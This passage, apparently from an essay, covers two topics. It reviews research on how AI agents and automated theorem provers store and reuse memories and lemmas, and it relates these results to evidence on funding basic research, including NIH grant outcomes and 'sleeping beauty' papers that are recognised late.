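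AI agents usually choose memories by their similarity to the current task. *MemCredit* (2026) reports that, across its combined set of tasks, similarity was almost unrelated to whether a memory improved an agent's decisions. In 86.9% of cases, changing what the agent remembered made no measurable difference. The average benefit was about six times as large after a failure as at other times. On household tasks in a text game, choosing memories by predicted usefulness alone scored 84.3%, and giving similarity equal weight lowered this to 78.4%.

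A memory that changes nothing today may be decisive on another occasion, like the workshop's clear reading, so the 86.9% doesn't mean that most memories can be deleted. But storing everything carries risks besides taking up space. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's memories shape its decisions, which shape what it stores, so a single bad entry can do harm for many steps.

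### Libraries of lemmas that nobody borrowed

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a computer can check whether a stored result is correct and whether a later proof uses it. A lemma is a result proved as a step towards a larger theorem, and mathematicians reuse good ones for centuries. Several AI systems try to build libraries of lemmas.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the published records of LEGO-Prover, an AI system that had learned over 20,000 lemmas while working on competition problems. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the instructions for attempts that solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When only the lemma's name had to recur, the count rose to six.

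When each problem had its own library, so that nothing could carry over from one to another, the system solved only one fewer of 12 problems than the original version did. A second system, TroVE, wrote small programs to reuse on mathematics questions. It kept 15 functions and reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions. Preventing all reuse significantly improved its accuracy on two of the four subjects tested.

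LEGO-Prover had nevertheless outperformed a simpler method that kept no library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, traced its advantage to extra computation. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1% with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and its lead over the simpler method was within the normal variation between runs. They also found no sign that the system had reused lemmas with small changes.

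These results are strong evidence against the two systems' forecasts but weaker evidence against libraries in general. Competition problems vary, and standard libraries already contain much of what these problems have in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been little left worth reusing.

### Newer libraries that do get used

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a library on problems where reuse was certain to help, using families of theorems created so that the later ones build on lemmas from the earlier ones. The system solved 19.8% of these theorems when it kept its library and 7.3% when it started each theorem with an empty one.

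On ordinary competition-style theorems, the benefit was smaller. A model first attempted 9,968 theorems and stored the 5,546 proofs that passed the checker in a library. It then tried 744 different theorems and proved 49.5% of them without the library, 53.4% when shown the eight most relevant stored proofs, and 49.6% when shown eight random ones. The relevant proofs therefore helped it prove about 29 more theorems, and almost all of this gain depended on finding the right entries. In 92% of the cases where the model failed without the library but succeeded with the relevant proofs, the new proof did not simply copy one of them.

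*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) got a larger benefit from a smaller library, one of fewer than 100 lemmas. The system alternates between trying to prove theorems and revising the library. When revising, it groups similar intermediate results, looks for a more general lemma behind each group and, if the library is full, drops lemmas it has seldom used.

They built libraries from training problems in three areas of mathematics, then tested them on new theorems.

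| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on new theorems | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 |

On average across the three areas, 58% of the lemmas were useful on new theorems. Among lemmas that were useful at least once, those about inequalities were useful 2.7 times on average, compared with only about 1.2 times for those in the other two areas. Inequality problems probably share more methods, which makes it easier to predict whether a lemma will be useful.

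The choice of what to keep mattered as much as having a library. DreamProver proved 104 of 154 inequalities with its full method and 55 without a library. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the repeated tidying and the grouping of similar results, the library grew too large to search well and the system proved only 53. DreamProver also used about half as many tokens per new theorem as an earlier system, not counting the work of building the library.

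### Proposing thousands of lemmas for one theorem

Another approach is to generate many possible lemmas for a single hard theorem before knowing how to prove it. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system that does this for International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

1. The system proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, it might guess that the function is periodic, or that it never takes the same value twice.
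2. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and puts the proved ones in a pool of lemmas. It uses these to suggest more conjectures.
3. After several days, the pool holds thousands of lemmas. The system drops the irrelevant ones and those with very short proofs, and ranks the rest.
4. It attempts the original problem with a few hundred of the highest-ranked lemmas.

The ranking favours lemmas that the system rarely managed to prove, because these often turned out to be crucial. This fits the idea that computational information is valuable for the work it saves. If the final proof needs a lemma that took hundreds of attempts to prove, keeping it saves the system far more work than keeping one it could prove again in a moment.

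ByteDance's systems proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, one of them after the deadline. Three of the five proofs needed Seed-Prover's large pool. The pool therefore contained enough useful lemmas, but the results don't show how many of the others were wasted effort. Seed-Prover was also given the theorem it had to prove, so its forecasting problem was easier than LEGO-Prover's. DreamProver notes that Seed-Prover's pool does not carry over to other problems.

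Forecasts of usefulness can hurt a search, as ByteDance found with its companion system for geometry. A geometry proof often depends on adding the right extra point or line to the figure. ByteDance trained one model to propose additions without seeing the statement to be proved, and another to predict how many steps remained. In long searches, the second model's errors made results worse, so ByteDance left it out of the final system. That system still solved 43 of 50 past IMO geometry problems, one more than the leading rival.

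Other recent provers depend less on speculation. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system that proposes one lemma at a time and keeps each proved lemma for later steps. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) must name the theorems each new lemma will serve, and it is instructed to reuse or generalize an existing lemma before adding a similar one. These rules prevent clutter, but they also exclude any lemma whose use nobody can yet name.

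### The case for research without a known use

Research funders face the same choice on a larger scale. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, made the best-known case for funding research without requiring a practical use. He argued that James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who studied electromagnetic waves with no practical aim, deserved more credit for radio than Guglielmo Marconi, who built working equipment. Flexner accepted that giving researchers this freedom would waste some money, but thought the successes would far outweigh the waste.

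His examples show that research without a known use can be extremely valuable, but they don't show how often it is. He chose them because they had succeeded, and people rarely write about research that never became useful.

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that a company that pays for basic research can often capture only a small part of the benefit, because the results are hard to predict and may be useful in many industries. Suppose a project costs 10 and brings society 30 on average, of which the company gets 5. The company will turn it down, although society would gain 20. Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to fund more basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover. Such companies resemble an agent that explores before it knows its goal and expects to face many different goals.

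Nelson's argument explains why a market may fund too little basic research. It does not tell a public funder which projects to choose.

### What became of medical research grants

Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are a good source of evidence because they fund both basic and applied research and can be traced to papers and patents. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, 2017) followed about 365,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, looking for patents that came directly from a grant and patents that cited papers the grant had supported.

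About 10% of grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited. Most of the visible practical use therefore came through other people's inventions. Li and colleagues found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely their results were to be cited by a patent.

This suggests that a stated practical aim doesn't predict later usefulness, at least among projects the NIH funds. It doesn't show that aims are irrelevant, since reviewers had already rejected many proposals of both kinds. Patent citations are also a rough measure. An inventor may cite a paper that made no difference to the invention, and a study that persuades doctors to abandon a harmful treatment may never appear in a patent. The other 70% of grants may still have been useful, and the most recent ones had had little time to attract citations.

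Reviewers' scores offer a more direct test of foresight. Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with their later results. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work, after allowing for the applicants' past record and institution. But Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed grants that reviewers had placed in the top fifth and found that the scores barely separated the more productive grants from the less productive ones. Reviewers seem able to make broad distinctions but not the fine ones that matter close to the funding cutoff.

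### If the NIH had been 40% smaller

In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat asked what would have been lost if NIH had been more selective. They used reviewers' scores to identify the past grants that NIH probably would not have funded with the smaller budget. They then searched the patents on 557 drugs approved in the United States between 2000 and 2023 for links to those grants.

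About 59% of the drugs had a patent that cited NIH-funded research, and about 51% had one that cited research from an at-risk grant, meaning one that reviewers had ranked lower. Far fewer had a patent that directly acknowledged such a grant. So research from these lower-ranked grants contributed to many of the same drugs as research from higher-ranked ones.

A drug counts toward the 51% if its patents cite even one paper from a grant at risk. Suppose these grants produce a fifth of all NIH-funded papers, and patents cite NIH-funded papers at random. A drug whose patents cite ten NIH-funded papers would then have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being counted. We would therefore expect a high figure even if no single low-ranked grant mattered much.

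A drug patent's citation of a grant-funded paper does not show that the drug would not exist without the grant. Another funder might have paid for the work, or another laboratory might have found the same result, just as one untested species can often substitute for another in the search for a drug. Citations may also miss grants that were essential to a drug, because those grants contributed through a chain of papers that the drug's patents never cite.

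The 2025 patent study traces successful drugs back to earlier grants, so it can show that much of their background came from low-ranked grants, but not what fraction of low-ranked grants helped produce a drug. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more low-ranked grant would need to know that fraction. The 2017 patent study comes closer because it follows grants forward, but it includes only the grants that NIH made. Neither study can show what the rejected proposals would have produced. To find out, a funder would have to support some of them anyway, perhaps by lottery, just as the caretaker would have to investigate some unpromising clues.

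### Papers recognized decades later

A funder that judges a project after five years may also judge too early. Bibliometricians call a paper that attracts little notice for a long time and then many citations a "sleeping beauty". Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched for them among 22 million papers. Their measure compares a paper's yearly citations, c(t), with a straight line, ℓ(t), drawn from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year:

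B = Σₜ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

The sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations for 50 years and then 50 in a single year scores 0 + 1 + … + 49 = 1,225.

A 1901 paper by Karl Pearson was among the high scorers. It introduced what is now principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data with many variables, but became widely cited only about a century later. The 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on quantum mechanics also scored high. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, since delays of every length occur. Many of the extreme cases owed their late success to another field, whose needs the original authors could hardly have foreseen.

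Citations measure attention, which can differ from usefulness, since researchers may cite a classic without relying on it. The larger problem is that the study can identify a sleeping beauty only after it starts to attract citations. Nobody can tell which of the papers that are still uncited will eventually matter, so the known cases cannot give the odds that a paper neglected today will turn out to be one of them.

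Long delays also reduce the present value of a result. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 1,000 that arrives after a century is worth about 52 now. That may be too little to justify an expensive project, but it is far more than the cost of keeping a finished paper in an archive. Sleeping beauties are therefore a better argument for preserving results and making them easy for other fields to find than for funding any particular project whose use nobody can foresee.
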